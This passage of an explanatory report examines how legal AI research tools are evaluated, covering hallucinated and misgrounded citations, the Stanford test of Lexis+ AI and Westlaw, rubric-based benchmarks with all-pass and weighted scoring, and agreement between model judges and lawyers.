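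Harder checks need a lawyer. A court may reject one part of a decision and leave the rest standing, or a new statute may displace a rule without naming the cases that applied it. The lawyer then has to work out whether the point in the answer is still good law.

A citation can pass all of these checks and still support a wrong answer. Asked about the constitutional standard for abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* and linked to a later case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. *Reynolds* is a real decision that describes the *Casey* test, and no court has overturned it. But the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The correct standard is now rational basis review, which is much easier for a restriction to satisfy. To catch the error, a reader who ran *Reynolds* through a citator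 would also have to recognise that the answer depended on *Casey* and check that case.

### Does it govern this case?

Software can compare court and jurisdiction labels to flag an Iowa decision in an answer about Virginia law, or a trial court decision that an answer presents as binding on a higher court. It could also have caught an error in an answer from Westlaw's research tool that described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing a U.S. Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court has the power to do.

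Checking whether an authority applies to the facts is harder. An answer to the trailer question could cite Virginia's real, current section on revoking acceptance and wrongly conclude that the haulier may return the trailers and stop paying. The haulier has a business finance lease and doesn't meet the section's conditions for revoking acceptance under one, but a program would have to classify the lease before it could flag the citation.

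### The Stanford test of commercial products

In *Hallucination-Free?* (final version 2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested the research product Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and two from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three retrieve documents before they answer. The researchers also tested GPT-4 without access to any documents. They registered their questions publicly before the test so that they could not choose ones they already knew a product would fail. They ran the questions between March and May 2024.

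Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or on how the law had changed, 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of these 22 asked for a case establishing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

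The researchers called an answer correct if it was factually accurate and relevant, even if it covered only part of the question. Any false statement made it incorrect. They then sorted the correct answers by their citations:

- A grounded answer cites relevant authorities that support its key claims.
- An ungrounded answer gives no citations for them.
- A misgrounded answer cites a source that doesn't support them or doesn't apply.

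The answer "The Constitution protects same-sex marriage" is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right, but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. A hallucination is an answer that is incorrect or misgrounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers count as incomplete.

One of three graders with legal expertise scored each answer by hand. A fourth, who had seen only the written instructions, rescored 48 answers and gave the same final label to 41 of them (85.4%). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.77. This is good agreement for legal grading, but with only 48 answers, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 73% to 93%.

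| Product | Accurate (correct and grounded) | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate in the last column is about as low as Lexis+ AI's, mainly because it so often failed to give a usable answer. Among complete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about a fifth and both Thomson Reuters products in more than two-fifths.

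The length of Westlaw's answers may partly explain its poor result. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and one false statement was enough for an answer to count as a hallucination. The researchers also compared each product's answers with the documents it had retrieved. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, so many of them would probably have remained even with better search. Poor retrieval was the most common cause for Lexis+ AI, contributing to 47% of its hallucinations.

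The 17% to 33% range includes answers that fabricate citations, misstate real cases, rely on overruled cases, or make plain errors of law. Ovcharov describes it more narrowly, as the share of answers with fabricated citations. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions to test whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, as vendors had suggested. They don't offer the range as an estimate of how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in daily use.

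### Thomson Reuters' reply

Thomson Reuters objected at first that the researchers had tested the wrong product. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) quotes the company's statement that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research in primary law, such as statutes and cases, and that Westlaw AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. The researchers ran their questions on the Westlaw tool in late May 2024, and it hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

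Thomson Reuters then disputed the Westlaw result, as Artificial Lawyer reported in *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (June 2024). Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, wrote that internal tests had found accuracy of about 90% "based on how our customers use it", which implies an error rate of about 10%. The tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study had found more errors because it included types of question that Westlaw's customers rarely or never ask.

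Both figures could be right. Suppose a tool gets 5% of routine questions wrong and 40% of difficult ones. If 86% of the questions are routine, its error rate will be about 10%. If only 20% are routine, its error rate will be 33%. As Guha and colleagues point out, nobody outside the company can tell whether this explains the gap, because Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions.

The study's results are some evidence against Dahn's explanation. Hallucination rates were also high on general research questions, including those from bar exam preparation. Accuracy was highest on the false-premise questions, which are probably the least like what customers ask. But the company's questions might still have been easier in some other way.

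The grading rules may also have differed. Dahn doesn't say whether one false sentence in an otherwise sound page made an answer inaccurate. The Stanford definition of an accurate answer also requires supporting citations, so the company's 90% is more comparable to the study's 42% than its 10% error rate is to the study's 33%. If Thomson Reuters gave outside lawyers a random sample of its questions and answers, they could regrade the answers by the Stanford rules and see how much of the gap remained.

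### Newer measurements

The Stanford figures describe products from spring 2024, but people still quote them in the present tense. For example, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) says that research systems with retrieval "do" hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. The language models available to vendors have improved greatly since 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the products hallucinate now.

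In one test, the best current models almost never invented a statute. *NitiBench+* (2026) had 33 models answer questions about Thai law from memory and checked every section they cited against a collection of Thai statutes, excluding citations that the collection couldn't confirm or rule out. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon invented 3 of 3,995 citations. Weaker models did far worse, with GLM 5.3 Flash inventing 14.9% of its citations and a version of it with additional legal training inventing 11.1%. Across all models, about four in five invented citations named a law that doesn't exist, and the rest cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

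Court decisions are probably harder to cite from memory, because there are millions of them and most are obscure. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, then checked the more than 8,000 case citations they produced in CourtListener and Westlaw. About 25% were false for the early GPT-3.5 models and only 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, but the rate rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. A citation counted as false only if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the cited location, so these rates leave out real cases that the models misdescribed.

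GPT-5.1 is old by now, and the rise shows only that one company's default model got worse at this task for a while. The prompts also resembled court filings in which judges had already found fake citations, so they may have caused more errors than usual. The newer results suggest that invented authority is becoming rare in the best models but remains common in cheaper ones. None of these tests repeats the Stanford questions on the current Lexis and Westlaw products, so they don't measure how much those products have improved.

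The errors that remain are harder to spot. Hicks reports that when Harvey tested AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes relied on real decisions that courts had since set aside. CourtListener's lookup would not catch these errors, because it would find the cases.

### Counting fake citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced false material, usually fake citations. It held 2,334 cases when *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) was published on November 23. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

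The database counts only errors someone caught. An opponent or a judge has to notice the problem, the court has to mention it in a decision, and Charlotin has to find that decision. Finding decisions is easier in the United States, where court records are more accessible. Fake cases are also easier to notice than real ones that a brief misdescribes. The database also overcounts slightly, because Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

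To turn the count into an error rate, we'd need to know how many filings people prepared with AI, which the database doesn't track. Charlotin logged 376 cases in the third quarter of 2026. If people had used AI for 10,000 filings that quarter, the rate would be 3.8%, but if they had used it for a million, it would be under 0.04%. Charlotin started the database to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem. He now thinks there aren't that many cases, "all things considered", and he may be right, but we can't tell from the count alone.

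The trend is a little more informative. The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop of 19%. Charlotin attributes the drop largely to better models and tools. This is plausible, especially since lawyers probably use AI more now, which would mean the error rate fell faster than the count. But lawyers may also be checking their citations more carefully, and Charlotin may still find more decisions from the most recent quarters. The fourth-quarter count of 117 covers little more than half the quarter.

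Regulators have responded mainly to invented and inaccurate citations. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Under a Texas proposal, anyone who signs a filing would vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. A lawyer could truthfully vouch for this while relying on a real decision that a later court had overruled, although the ordinary duty of competence would still apply.

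## Scoring an open-ended answer with a rubric

An answer can cite only real, current and applicable authority and still be wrong or incomplete. Most recent legal benchmarks therefore score the whole answer with a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. How a benchmark combines those marks strongly affects the score. On Legal Research Bench, the same answers from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.4% with partial credit and 42.9% without it.

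### From a reference answer to a list of criteria

*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one procedure in detail, for a benchmark of 649 questions on Chinese law, most of them based on real people's queries. For each question, a legal expert writes a reference answer and then lists what a response should contain and avoid. Each criterion must be legally correct, test only one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and include all the information the grader needs to apply it. "Identifies the controlling statute" would fail the last requirement, because the grader would have to know which statute controls. "States that § 8.2A-407 makes the haulier's promises irrevocable once it accepts the trailers" would meet it.

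The expert then gives each criterion a weight. In Legal Research Bench, weights run from one to three points, and at least one three-point criterion covers the central legal conclusion. According to Vals AI, the attorneys include only what a correct answer must contain. Here is an invented rubric for the trailer question, with twelve criteria like the real one:

| Criterion: the answer states that... | Points |
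|---|---|
| The haulier can't stop paying rent | 3 |
| The lessor isn't responsible for the defects | 3 |
| The lease is a finance lease | 3 |
| Under § 8.2A-407, the haulier's promises became irrevocable on acceptance | 3 |
| The haulier, not the lessor, selected the trailers | 2 |
| The haulier received the purchase agreement before signing | 2 |
| The haulier accepted the trailers | 2 |
| A finance lessor doesn't give the usual implied warranties | 2 |
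| The haulier gets the benefit of the manufacturer's warranty | 2 |
| The lease isn't a consumer lease | 1 |
| The haulier can't revoke its acceptance | 1 |
| The warranty claim now belongs in the manufacturer's bankruptcy | 1 |

The total is 25 points. Another attorney could reasonably give some criteria different weights or leave out the last one.

Experts can find it hard to follow their own rules for writing rubrics. In an example from Chen and colleagues, three creditors have claims on the same car: a repairer with a lien (a right to keep the car until paid), a creditor with a registered mortgage, and a creditor who holds the car under a later pledge. The model correctly ranks the lien first, the mortgage second and the pledge third. It gets 8 points for putting the lien first, 8 for putting the mortgage before the pledge, and 10 for the complete order. But the complete order already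 covers most of what the other two criteria reward, so the rubric largely rewards the same conclusion twice. Another criterion requires the answer both to cite Article 456 of China's Civil Code and to state its rule. The model states the rule without the article number and gets no points.

To limit any one expert's influence, several experts independently wrote rubrics for each question, and reviewers merged them. The project paid each expert $44 to $74 per question, about $154,000 in total. Chen and colleagues also tested each rubric on three Qwen models of different sizes. They flagged a question if a smaller model clearly outscored a larger one or if the scores were too close together, and dropped it if revision didn't help. This check can expose vague criteria, but it also removes questions that all the models answer equally well, so the remaining questions are probably harder than the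 original set.

### Two scores for the same answer

The weighted score is the share of available points that an answer earns, the same calculation as the reward in rubric training. The all-pass score ignores the weights. In Legal Research Bench, it is

all-pass score = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ × s

where each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and s is 1 if the cited sources check out and 0 if they don't. A single zero makes the whole product zero. The benchmark then averages each score over all the questions.

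Drozdov and colleagues describe three answers to the trailer question that failed in different ways. With the invented 25-point rubric, the scores would be:

| Model | Points | Weighted score | Sources | All-pass score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 25 | 100% | None cited | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 to 24 | 88% to 96% | Eight, all valid | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19 | 76% | Three | 0 |

Opus 4.8 missed one criterion, so its weighted score depends on whether that criterion was worth one, two or three points. It also depends on the total, which may not be 25. With twelve criteria worth one to three points each, Grok could score 76% only if the total was 17, 21, 25, 29, 33 or 34. Opus 4.8's weighted score is therefore between 82% and 97%, and Grok missed at least two criteria.

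All three answers get an all-pass score of zero, but a lawyer would use them differently. Kimi's answer is complete, but the lawyer would have to find a source for every point in it. Opus 4.8's answer comes with sources and has one gap. If the gap concerns revoking acceptance, the haulier still gets the right advice. If it concerns the lessor's responsibility, the response leaves half of the client's question without a correct answer. The all-pass score doesn't distinguish between these gaps, while the weighted score makes both look small.

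### How small misses add up

Suppose a rubric has nine criteria and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one. If the chances are independent, the model meets all nine only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). A model can therefore meet 90% of the criteria on average and still give an incomplete answer to most questions.

Opus 4.8 had a weighted score of 85.4%. With the average of 9.4 criteria per question, the same calculation gives 0.854⁹·⁴, or about 23%. Its actual all-pass score was 42.9%, even though some of its answers may have failed only on their sources. Rubrics of uneven length explain part of the difference. If half the questions had five criteria and half had fourteen, the prediction would rise to about 28%. Most of the rest probably comes from clustering, where the model misses several criteria on some questions and none on others.

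Opus 4.8's two scores also show roughly how it did on the questions it failed. If it earned all the points on 42.9% of questions, it must have earned about 74% of the points on the others to average 85.4%. That average doesn't describe a typical answer, because about four in ten answers were complete and the rest were missing around a quarter of the points on average.

Different models also tend to fail the same questions. Drozdov and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.40 among models' pass-or-fail results on the same question. The correlation would be about 0 if a model's chance of passing did not depend on the question, and 1 if all thirteen models always passed or failed together.

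Clustering can even reverse a ranking, because a model that spreads its misses over many questions will do worse on all-pass than one that concentrates them on a few. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a higher weighted score than GLM-5.1 (80.9% compared with 76.8%) but a lower all-pass score (23.2% compared with 27.6%). The all-pass difference is small enough to be due to chance, and invalid sources may have contributed to it.

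Across all thirteen models, about 27% of answers passed and 30% missed at least one of the most important criteria, those worth three points. The largest group, 39%, missed only criteria worth one or two points, and another 4% failed only on their sources. Drozdov and colleagues point out that the one- and two-point criteria often require a particular statute or controlling authority, so these omissions aren't necessarily trivial.

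### Longer rubrics, lower scores

The all-pass score falls from 41.8% on questions with six or fewer criteria to 15.2% on questions with thirteen or more. Complex questions tend to need longer rubrics, which explains some of the drop. But Drozdov and colleagues found that each additional criterion was associated with 11% lower odds of passing, even after controlling for the area of law, the number of required sources and whether the question involved reconciling authorities. For a question with an average chance of passing, one more criterion would lower the chance from 27% to about 25%, and five more to about 17%.

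The score depends partly on how finely the expert divides the answer into criteria. Splitting a criterion in two shouldn't change an all-pass score if the grader is strict, since the answer still needs both halves to pass. But a lenient grader may accept a combined criterion when the answer contains only the main half. Each extra criterion also gives the grader another chance to fail a good answer by mistake. An expert who writes down every step of the reasoning will probably also require some steps that a colleague would take for granted.

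Splitting a criterion always affects the weighted score of a half-right answer. If a three-point criterion requires the answer both to cite § 8.2A-407 and to explain it, an answer that only explains it gets no points. The same answer gets some of the points if citing and explaining are separate criteria.

Benchmark designers have a lot of freedom in choosing how many criteria a rubric has. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average rubric in the APEX benchmark went from 29 criteria to 15 between versions, partly because new cases had shorter rubrics and partly because the team removed "excess" criteria from old ones. If a model had an independent 90% chance of meeting each criterion, this change would raise its all-pass score, the share of answers that meet every criterion, from about 5% to 21%. APEX reports the average share of criteria met,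 which would stay at 90% in this example.

### How the main benchmarks differ

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, or LAB, has some of the longest rubrics. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task about the fictional $458 million purchase of a software company. The agent has to search the company's files, including eight important contracts, for terms that apply if its ownership changes, then write a report on the risks. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. One criterion requires the agent to state that a certain licence stops being exclusive after the sale, and another requires it to calculate the total financial exposure. An agent completes a task only if it meets every criterion.

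LAB supplies all the documents the agent needs, so it tests drafting and analysis more than legal research. It has grown since its release in May, and Mercor's *Harvey LAB* page now lists 1,749 public tasks with more than 100,000 criteria.

PRBench (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), from the AI data company Scale AI, includes 500 legal questions from a wide range of countries. Experts first place each criterion in one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then choose a weight between −10 and +10. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and an answer loses points for each fault it has. Unlike the rubrics in Legal Research Bench, PRBench's rubrics include optional extras, worth one to three points each. An all-pass rule would make little sense here because an answer could fail for lacking something the rubric's author considered unnecessary.

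LexRubric uses the same range of weights. micro1's *LegalReasonBench* also has penalties. Each of its 50 legal matters has two to five successive assignments.

| Benchmark | Criteria per question or task | Main score | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Research Bench | 9 | All-pass, with source check | Claude Opus 4.8, 42.9% (original study); Gemini 4 Carbon, 55.77% (November 2026) |
| LAB | About 60 | All-pass | Gemini 4 Argon, 27.08% (November 2026) |
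| PRBench, legal questions | 17 | Weighted, with penalties | Muse Spark 1.3, 61.23% (2026) |
| APEX, law cases | 14 | Share of criteria met | GPT-5, 77.9% (November 2025) |
| LexRubric | 19 | Weighted, with penalties | Kimi K2.6, 75.21% (2026) |
| LegalReasonBench | 18 per assignment | Weighted, with penalties | Gemini 4 Argon, 50.8% (2026) |

We can't use these percentages to determine which test is hardest or where models are closest to professional standards. For example, Kimi K2.6 had the highest score on LexRubric, 75.21%, and its weighted score on Legal Research Bench was almost the same, at 75.3%. But its all-pass score on that benchmark was only 15.5%, the third lowest of thirteen. Someone who saw only its LexRubric result might expect far more complete answers than it gave on U.S. research questions.

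The LAB results show the effect of long rubrics most clearly. In Vals AI's table of November 19, 2026, which covers 120 private tasks, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.08% of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% and completed 16.25%. The two models were less than two percentage points apart on criteria met but almost eleven points apart on tasks completed.

If each task had 60 independent criteria, a model would have to meet about 98.9% of them to complete half the tasks. Gemini 4 Argon, which met 96.3%, would complete only about 10% of tasks, so its misses also seem to be concentrated in certain tasks.

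All-pass scores have nonetheless risen quickly. In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 7.1% of private tasks in May. Harvey has since corrected some of those tasks and Vals AI has improved the harness, so not all of the increase is due to better models.

### Should one miss fail the whole answer?

Grupen and colleagues argue that lawyers don't get partial credit for catching most of the problems in a deal. In their view, a report that identifies eight of ten risks is "materially incomplete", not 80% useful. A missed risk could change the price or force the lawyers to redo their analysis.

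This is a good argument for failing a report that misses a risk, but LAB's rule is stricter. Each of the nine issues in the example has four to nine criteria, covering the facts, a severity rating, the financial exposure and a recommended action. A report that identified all nine issues but left out one severity rating would also get zero. To defend this result, Harvey would have to show that all 57 criteria are essential. The argument works better for Legal Research Bench, whose attorneys had to judge each criterion necessary for a correct answer.

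micro1 objects that all-pass scoring would discard useful information. None of the eight models in its main comparison met every criterion of a single matter without triggering a penalty, in about 1,200 attempts. They would all have scored zero, although their weighted scores ranged from 31.9% to 50.8%.

Partial credit also shows where the models struggled. Claude Fable 5.1 stated the governing rule correctly about four times in five in matters where the files contained the governing law, and about two times in five in matters where it had to find the law itself. The two sets contain different matters, so some of this gap may come from their difficulty. But micro1 examined the logs of 64 failures in matters that required research. In most of them, the model never came across the governing authority. In a fifth, it found the authority and stated it correctly but misapplied it. These two problems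 need different fixes, and a developer could not tell from a score of zero which one had occurred.

The scores of zero are partly due to micro1 counting a whole matter as one task, with an average of about 38 required points. Models met every required point on 9% of individual assignments, so an all-pass score for each assignment would have been low but not zero.

How much information the all-pass score loses depends on how often models succeed. In *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis reports that 13 of 28 models completed no tasks in its first run of LAB, so the all-pass score couldn't rank those 13 against each other. On Legal Research Bench, the best and worst of that benchmark's original 13 models were 30 points apart on the all-pass score and 17 on the weighted score. The all-pass scores were less precise, though, so each gap was about ten times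 its standard error, and the two scores separated strong models from weak ones about equally well.

The same set of marks produces both scores, so benchmarks can publish both with almost no extra work, as Vals AI does. The all-pass score is more useful to someone who plans to act on an answer, and partial credit helps a developer see what to improve. Harvey suggests using the marks on individual criteria to train agents.

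Reporting how often an answer meets all of the most important criteria would also help. On Legal Research Bench, this figure was 70.5% across all thirteen models, compared with an all-pass score of 27.2%. A lawyer planning to check and complete an answer might find it more useful than either of the usual scores. Artificial Analysis now publishes a similar measure, a "near-pass" rate for work that misses no more than one or two criteria. That rate isn't weighted by importance, though, so missing the main conclusion counts the same as missing a date.

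### Valid answers that don't fit the rubric

An expert who writes criteria from one reference answer may require one line of reasoning. The trailer lease makes the haulier's payments "absolute and unconditional", and § 8.2A-407 preserves such clauses. An answer could rely on the clause to explain why the haulier must keep paying, without mentioning that the statute independently makes the haulier's promises irrevocable. Many lawyers would accept that explanation, but under the invented rubric the answer would miss a three-point criterion, which would lower its weighted score to 88% and its all-pass score to zero.

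The obvious remedy is to write the criterion so that either explanation counts. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a review of eight grading methods, recommends rubrics that give credit for alternative paths. It also finds that writing the rubric for the specific task improves a model judge's agreement with human graders more than anything else does. Experts therefore have to identify acceptable alternatives in advance, or add them when a good answer takes an unexpected route, rather than make the criteria vague.

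Having several experts write the rubric, as in LexRubric, should help if they drop requirements that only one of them considers necessary. If they keep every requirement that anyone suggests, the rubric becomes stricter and leaves less room for alternatives.

Even careful rubrics contain criteria that other experts reject. Independent experts who reviewed PRBench's criteria accepted 93.9% of them as accurate, relevant and well constructed. If the rejected criteria were spread at random, only about a third of 17-criterion rubrics would contain none. The true share of rubrics without any is probably higher, because disputed criteria are likely to cluster in difficult questions. One bad criterion takes a few points off a good answer in a weighted score, but makes the question impossible to pass in an all-pass score.

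Harvey removed 17 criteria from LAB's private set after finding that no agent could meet them. If each was in a different task, 14% of the 120 tasks had been impossible to complete. With about 60 criteria per task, the same 17 would have lowered a score averaged across all criteria by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

### False statements that cost nothing

A rubric that lists only required points also has the opposite fault, because an answer can meet every criterion and still contain bad advice. Suppose an answer to the trailer question makes all twelve points and then tells the haulier to sell the trailers to cover its losses. The haulier doesn't own them, so selling them could expose it to a second claim from the lessor, but the answer would still get full marks under the invented rubric. Legal Research Bench also gives points only for required elements. Its source check can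 catch a bad link but not an unsourced false sentence, unless the sentence contradicts something the rubric requires. Its all-pass rule is more lenient in this respect than the Stanford test of commercial products, in which any false statement made an answer incorrect.

Penalties are one remedy. In PRBench, the score for an answer is

score = (points earned − penalty points) / positive points available

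If an answer earns 14 of 20 points and incurs an 8-point penalty, it scores (14 − 8) / 20, or 30%. Akyürek and colleagues compare categories of criteria with a second formula, which adds the total of all possible penalties to both the numerator and the denominator. If the possible penalties total 10 points, the same answer scores (6 + 10) / (20 + 10), or 53%. An empty answer would score 10/30, or 33%, because it incurs no penalties. Readers therefore need to know which formula produced a weighted score to make much sense of it.

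micro1 uses larger penalties. One matter asks for arguments about a judge's refusal to give the jury an instruction on justification. Models wrote that an appeal court should review the refusal for abuse of discretion, which favours the trial judge, when it should decide the point afresh. The mistake cost 30 points. The three highest-scoring models triggered about a quarter of the penalties they could have, while GPT-6 Astra, which scored lower, triggered about an eighth. The leaders made more of the required points but were also worse at leaving out wrong ones.

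The penalties also make padding a less reliable way to raise a score. Gemini 4 Argon scored about 18 points higher when it wrote twice as much for the same assignment, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored slightly lower when they wrote longer answers.

However, an expert can write a penalty only for a mistake that someone has predicted. The advice to sell the trailers would probably go unpenalized. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses a broader check. It compares each piece of work with the task's documents and gives zero to any that contains a material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead the reader about something important.

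This changed how some models compare. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model in the top fifteen, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored only 8.9%. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 met 94.4%, averaged 0.03 hallucinations and came first with 20.8%. Muse Spark 1.3 also leads the legal table that Scale AI publishes for PRBench, where GPT-6.2 Astra, second on the Artificial Analysis test, scores only 43.08. The reversal could be due to the benchmarks' different tasks, among other causes, but PRBench's penalties may also miss many of the false statements that a full check would catch.

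A check like this is practical on LAB because a grader can compare each statement with the task's documents, which contain the facts. An answer to a legal research question may draw on any statute or decision in the country, so a grader making the same check would have to repeat much of the research.

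## Lawyers and language models as graders

Even with a well-written rubric, a lawyer or a model has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Lawyers who mark the same answer often disagree, and the model judges that do most of the marking in large benchmarks also make mistakes. Benchmark builders usually check a model judge against lawyers before relying on it, but the results of these checks are easy to misread.

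### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of criteria that two graders mark the same way. This can be high for a bad reason. If most answers meet most criteria, two graders who handed out passes at random would still agree much of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we'd expect if each grader kept the same pass rate but chose at random which criteria to pass.

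Suppose two attorneys mark the same 100 criteria. They both pass 60, both fail 20, and each passes 10 that the other fails. They agree on 80% of the criteria, and each passes 70%. By chance, they would both pass 49% (0.7 × 0.7) and both fail 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

Now suppose that each attorney passes 90 of the 100 criteria and they never fail the same one. They still agree on 80%, but chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is −0.11. Their marks provide no evidence that they can recognise a bad answer.

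### How far lawyers agree

Vals AI used only human graders for its October 2025 study of research products. Lawyers and law librarians scored each response for accuracy (50% of the total), the quality of its sources (40%) and its form (10%). To keep the grading blind, Vals AI removed details that would identify the product, such as links to the product's own database, but kept public links so that graders could check them. At least two people graded each response, and Vals AI averaged their scores. A third grader checked any result of zero.

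Averaging limits the effect of one harsh grader but hides disagreement. An average of 60 could come from two 60s or from a 40 and an 80. The rule about zeros is sensible, since a zero is the most drastic mark a response can get, but it corrects only scores that are too low, and nobody checked full marks in the same way.

Graders can disagree widely about the same answer. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, three blind reviewers graded each of 45 answers out of 100. The highest and lowest marks for an answer were 23.9 points apart on average. The mean of the three marks was much more reliable than any single mark, with an estimated reliability of 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

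Averages work less well when graders disagree about the law. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer to a Thai bar exam question that three examiners marked 1, 7 and 8. They disagreed about a point that the regulation didn't address. Three model judges gave the answer between 5.5 and 6, close to the examiners' average of 5.3, though no examiner gave a mark in that range. A benchmark builder who picks the judge that agrees best with the panel's average will rule out any judge that reads the law as the examiner who gave the 1 did, whether or not that reading is right.

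Guha (2026), in *LegalBench2*, argues that this kind of disagreement is normal because much legal work is better or worse rather than right or wrong, and experts may reasonably disagree about its quality. *JudgmentBench* offers some evidence. Its 51 practising lawyers compared pairs of model-written work products, such as a client email or a list of questions for potential jurors. A lawyer's choice between two levels of quality matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The lawyers generally saw different versions of the documents, which probably lowered the agreement rate.

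### How Vals AI checked its model judge

Vals AI replaced human graders with GPT-5.4 for Legal Research Bench after a calibration study. Three attorneys and three language models being considered as judges marked 341 criteria from 45 model answers to 15 questions. Drozdov and colleagues treated the attorneys' majority verdict on each criterion as correct, which gave 231 passes and 110 fails. The last two columns below are calculated from the error rates in the paper.

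| Judge | Agrees with majority | Kappa | Fails criteria the majority passed | Passes criteria the majority failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.715 | 10% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 0.726 | 14% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.708 | 15% | 10% |

GPT-5.4 wrongly passed 19 of the 341 criteria and wrongly failed 24. The paper reports these errors as 5.6% and 7.0%, which look smaller because they are shares of all the criteria. The 24 wrongly failed criteria are 10.4% of the 231 that GPT-5.4 should have passed.

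Vals AI chose GPT-5.4 because it gave undeserved credit about as often as it withheld deserved credit, so its overall pass rate was closest to the attorneys'. This is a good reason if the aim is to estimate an average score. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave undeserved credit about half as often as GPT-5.4, so it might be a better choice for training a model on the verdicts or identifying which individual answers are safe to use.

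Drozdov and colleagues conclude that all three judges exceed the human baseline, because the attorneys agreed on only 83.4% of criteria, but the judges' figures measure a different kind of agreement. According to the notes to the paper's table, the 83.4% compares one attorney with another, although the main text describes it as agreement with the majority. The judges' figures compare a model with the majority of three attorneys, which is easier to match because taking the majority reduces the effect of individual mistakes.

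We can convert one measure into the other. Let u be the share of criteria on which all three attorneys agreed. On each of the rest, two attorneys outvoted the third, so only one of the three possible pairs agreed. Pairwise agreement is therefore

u + (1 − u)/3 = 83.4%

which makes u about 75%. On a split criterion, two of the three attorneys are in the majority, so an attorney's average agreement with the majority is

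u + 2(1 − u)/3 = 92%

The attorneys therefore scored about 92% on the measure on which GPT-5.4 scored 87.4%. The comparison is unfair to GPT-5.4 because each attorney's own vote helped decide the majority. When the attorneys split on a criterion, two of them always count as right.

A fairer comparison would set GPT-5.4 against each attorney separately. Its average agreement with a single attorney must be between about 79%, if all 43 of its errors were on criteria where the attorneys were unanimous, and about 87%, if all were on the 85 or so criteria that divided them. Criteria that divide lawyers are probably harder for models too, so the true figure is more likely to be in the upper half of this range. GPT-5.4 seems to agree with an attorney about as often as another attorney does, but the study doesn't show that it agrees more often. Vals AI could test this by having a fourth attorney mark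 the same 341 criteria and comparing those marks with the same majority.

The sample is also small, covering 15 of the benchmark's 413 questions, or fewer than two on average for each of its eight areas of law. The differences in kappa between the three judges are far too small to rank them. Drozdov and colleagues checked whether easy questions were inflating the results. After they dropped four questions on which nearly all the marks were the same, each judge's kappa fell by less than 0.01.

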